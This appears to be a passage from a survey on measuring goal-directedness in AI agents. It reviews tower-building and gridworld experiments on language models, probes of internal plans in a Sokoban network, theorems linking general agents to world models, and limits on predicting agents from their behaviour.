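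Researchers asked language models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm tall, and a model could measure it any number of times, with random errors. To estimate *R*ᶜ, the tower height that a model's measuring ability should produce, they first asked each model only to find a block's height. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well while building. Random towers average 15 cm. If *R*ᶜ is 17 cm and the model builds a 16 cm tower, its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5.

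Most of the eight models, all from early 2025 or before, fell short of full goal-directedness. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and started building anyway. A prompt telling a model to "really go for it" improved results, but they still fell short.

This measure addresses a problem that also affects outcome devaluation, where an animal may fail to adjust because it is confused. But it assumes that a model's performance on the small tasks shows its full ability, and that the model can work out how those tasks fit together. It also measures only how well the model pursues the stated goal. Developers may have trained these models to finish quickly, so a model that measures once may be trading accuracy for speed.

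An agent can also seem determined merely because it tends to repeat itself. Some weaker models got stuck repeating the same measurement, because producing an output several times made them more likely to produce it again. Everitt and colleagues note that counting measurements is not enough to tell this habit from deliberate effort.

### A language model and a useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with a search for internal signals. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model received each whole grid as a text drawing, reasoned in writing, and chose one step at a time towards a goal square. The researchers generated 300 grids, ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes, and ran the model ten times on each.

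The model chose an optimal step 97.3% of the time in the smallest grids and 78.7% in the largest. It always did so on open floors, but only 66.6% of the time in mazes with a single route between any two points.

The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and goal. These changes keep the shortest route the same length, and none of them significantly affected performance. The model therefore probably wasn't relying on memorised layouts, though a model following a general rule such as "step towards the goal unless a wall is in the way" would also pass this test. The test could also miss a directional bias. If the original grids had goals in all directions, a model that was worse at going left would do worse on some reflected grids and better on others, so its average would hardly change.

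Three further kinds of grid contained a key. In the first, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. In the second, the key was useless because there was no door. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key, compared with at most about half for moves in random directions.

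The third kind had two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it. With only about 100 runs of each, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Removing the door resembles contingency degradation. With the door in place, the model can reach the goal only if it has the key, so the key raises the probability of success from 0 to 1. Without the door, the model can reach the goal with or without the key, so Δ*P* is 1 − 1 = 0. A model that collected keys regardless of their use would still have collected this one every time, so the fall from 100% to 17% shows that its behaviour depended on the situation. Some of the remaining 17% may be runs in which the key lay on a good route, because the model picked it up automatically on reaching its square. But the direction of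 the non-optimal moves suggests that the key did attract the model. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

The comparison with rats is limited because a rat must discover that its action no longer matters, whereas the model's input showed that there was no door. The fall is also what the rule "if there is a door, fetch the key" would produce. A better test would keep a locked door in the grid but add an open route around it. A model that followed this rule would still fetch the key, while one whose choice depended on what the key was for would not.

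### Reading a map and a plan

Internal signals can help explain such choices. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), by Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo, sets out a strict check for systems whose workings are fully known. An observer assigns beliefs to each internal state, then checks that new inputs change those beliefs according to Bayes's rule and that every action is the best given the beliefs and a goal. Nobody can yet describe a large language model's internal states well enough to do this.

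Arghal and colleagues instead used probes, which are small programs trained to predict some fact from the activity inside a network. One probe reconstructed the grid from the model's activity before the model began to reason, and identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It usually marked the right squares for the model's position and the goal, but it also marked their neighbours, and it was poor at finding walls. In the largest grids, its best estimates of the two positions were less than two squares off on average.

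The researchers checked whether the model's errors made sense given this blurred map. On average, 57.9% of the steps that were wrong in the real grid were right in the decoded map. This is only modest evidence that the model acted on the map, because one or two of the four possible steps are usually right in any grid. Perhaps a quarter to a half of the errors would therefore be right in an unrelated map by chance. The decoded map also predicted the model's steps less well overall than the real grid did (82.5% of steps correct, compared with 86.9%).

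Another probe was used to predict the model's next ten steps. It got the first step right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards. Both the map and longer sequences of steps became harder to decode after reasoning. At best, the probe predicted all of the first five steps correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. But routes often continue in a straight line, so a probe that found only the first direction and repeated it would also beat guessing easily.

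A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. To test for use, the researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity recorded on a grid in which the model or the goal had moved. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, either where the model processed the grid or just before it gave its answer. Replacing all the activity that encodes the grid is close to showing the model a different grid, so the result doesn't identify a goal signal. The evidence is weaker than in the fruit fly, where resetting one group of cells changed the direction the fly walked.

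### Changing the plan inside a network

Stronger evidence comes from a smaller network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network that learns the game from reward, without a built-in model or search procedure. It has a memory and runs several rounds of computation before each move. Such networks play better when they have extra time before moving, as Taufeeque and colleagues also reported in 2024, but complicated learned rules could explain this improvement.

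Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of this type. They trained probes to predict, for every square on the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probes were far more accurate when they used the network's memory than when they used only the picture of the board. The combined predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

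The network built these routes during its computation, extending them forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately. In some examples the network first marked a short route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one. It also revised its routes in unfamiliar levels where walls appeared or disappeared.

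Bush and colleagues tested whether the routes affected behaviour by building levels with a short and a long route to the same result. They changed the network's memory to mark squares on the short route as "never" and to add an arrow at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, depending on which of its three layers they changed.

| What took the long route | Probe-based changes | Random changes of similar size |
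|---|---|---|
| The player | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The experimenters supplied only the first arrow, and the network filled in the rest of the route. This is good evidence that the network's choices depend on an internal plan. However, the 200 levels of each kind came from only 25 designs, which the researchers rotated and reflected.

The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from selected examples. The experiments also do not show that the network has a goal that can change. It learned to put boxes on targets, and nobody tested whether it would avoid a target that had lost its value. It may plan towards a goal that training fixed, much as the Gapps compiler built a goal into a robot's rules.

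The result doesn't extend to every skilled network either. The Go network and Google DeepMind's chess network play well without search, and the language model's useless key shows that a learned association can interfere with a competent route, so an experimenter has to examine each skill separately.

### What an agent must know to reach many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned what its actions lead to. "World model" can refer to many kinds of system, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, but in this theorem it means an estimate of the probability of each next state after each action.

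Suppose an agent can pull a lever that delivers a pellet with a fixed probability, which the experimenter doesn't know. The experimenter gives the agent a choice between two goals:

- turn left, then pull ten times and get at most *k* pellets;
- turn right, then pull ten times and get more than *k* pellets.

A competent agent turns towards the goal it is more likely to achieve. If the true probability is 0.7, it turns right when *k* is 6 or less and left when *k* is 7 or more, because it has a 35% chance of getting at most six pellets and a 62% chance of getting at most seven. This switching point shows that the probability is about 0.7. The experimenter can repeat this for other actions and results without looking inside the agent.

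If *P* is a true probability and *P̂* is the estimate from the agent's choices, the theorem guarantees that:

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

Here *n* is the largest number of steps in a goal, and *δ* is how far the agent may fall short of the best possible success rate. If *P* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.1 for goals with 51 steps and about 0.01 for goals with 5,001. This bound does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results, because their choices need not reveal any of these probabilities.

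The proof assumes a finite, fully observable world with fixed probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumptions that the agent observes everything and never acts at random, and shows that simpler goals are enough. In the lever example, "more than seven pellets" covers 56 different orders in which pellets could arrive, whereas this newer proof needs goals with only two alternative sequences.

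Real agents may do very well at some goals and very badly at others, in which case the theorem's guarantee does not hold. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. They still recovered fairly accurate probabilities from the agents, and the average error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

The theorem concerns the information in an agent's choices, not how the agent makes them. A giant table of a planner's stored answers would pass all the tests, and an experimenter could recover the probabilities from it, even though the table would never predict anything. Richens and colleagues state that they have not shown that agents use their models to plan. The theorem does rule out sets of rules that reach a wide range of distant goals but contain no information about the consequences of actions.

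### What behaviour in one setting leaves open

Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new setting. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It has exact information about how well each works on its usual patients, and its goal is for as many as possible to recover. It then has to treat people who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level.

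The table shows two sets of beliefs the AI might have about how blood pressure affects recovery, worked out from their equations.

| Patients | Treatment | Recovery under first set | Recovery under second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | A | 60% | 60% |
| Usual | B | 40% | 40% |
| Blood pressure fixed | A | 80% | 40% |
| Blood pressure fixed | B | 20% | 80% |

Both sets of beliefs match everything an observer could record about the usual patients, including their blood pressure. But for the new patients, the first set leads the AI to choose A, and the second leads it to choose B.

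Bellot and colleagues prove under what conditions an observer can rule out some of an agent's choices in a new setting. An observer who knows that something has changed, but not how, cannot rule out any choice. Observing the agent in more settings narrows the possibilities. These limits apply even to an agent that always makes the best choice given its beliefs, and uncertainty about its goal makes prediction harder.

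An experimenter with a copy of the agent can often avoid the problem by running it in the new setting. This is a major advantage over animal research, but it works only for settings the experimenter thinks of and can simulate.

### Whether goals depend on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They say a score measures how well a system fits the observer's chosen model, not a property of the system itself. The balloon experiment supports part of their argument, because the same path counted as an agent's or a device's depending on whether the observer allowed goals to change.

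Some of their examples are less convincing. In one, a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese, where wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. The mouse then scores zero on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, however much it wants cheese. But the measure is meant to report evidence, and the mouse's behaviour in an empty grid provides none. An experimenter can add cheese and test the mouse again. In another example, two mice compete for the cheese. The best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. That limits what researchers can compute, but it doesn't make the answer depend on the observer.

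Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a probe to identify a network's task from its stored numbers. The probe did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can achieve the same goal in too many different ways for a probe to recognise it. This is a good reason not to expect one probe to work on every network, but the tasks only required sorting points into two groups, and the probe may have missed information that was there. Bush and colleagues succeeded by training probes on one network's activity and then changing that activity.

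Their strongest objection is about how precisely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to cheese might want that piece, any cheese or any food, and all three descriptions predict the same run. An experimenter can tell these apart by swapping the piece, or by devaluing cheese and then offering a choice of foods. Some finer description will always remain untested, such as wanting cheese only on weekdays, so anyone who attributes a goal has to specify which alternatives the experiments have excluded. Once two observers agree on those alternatives and on the test, the result doesn't depend on either of them.
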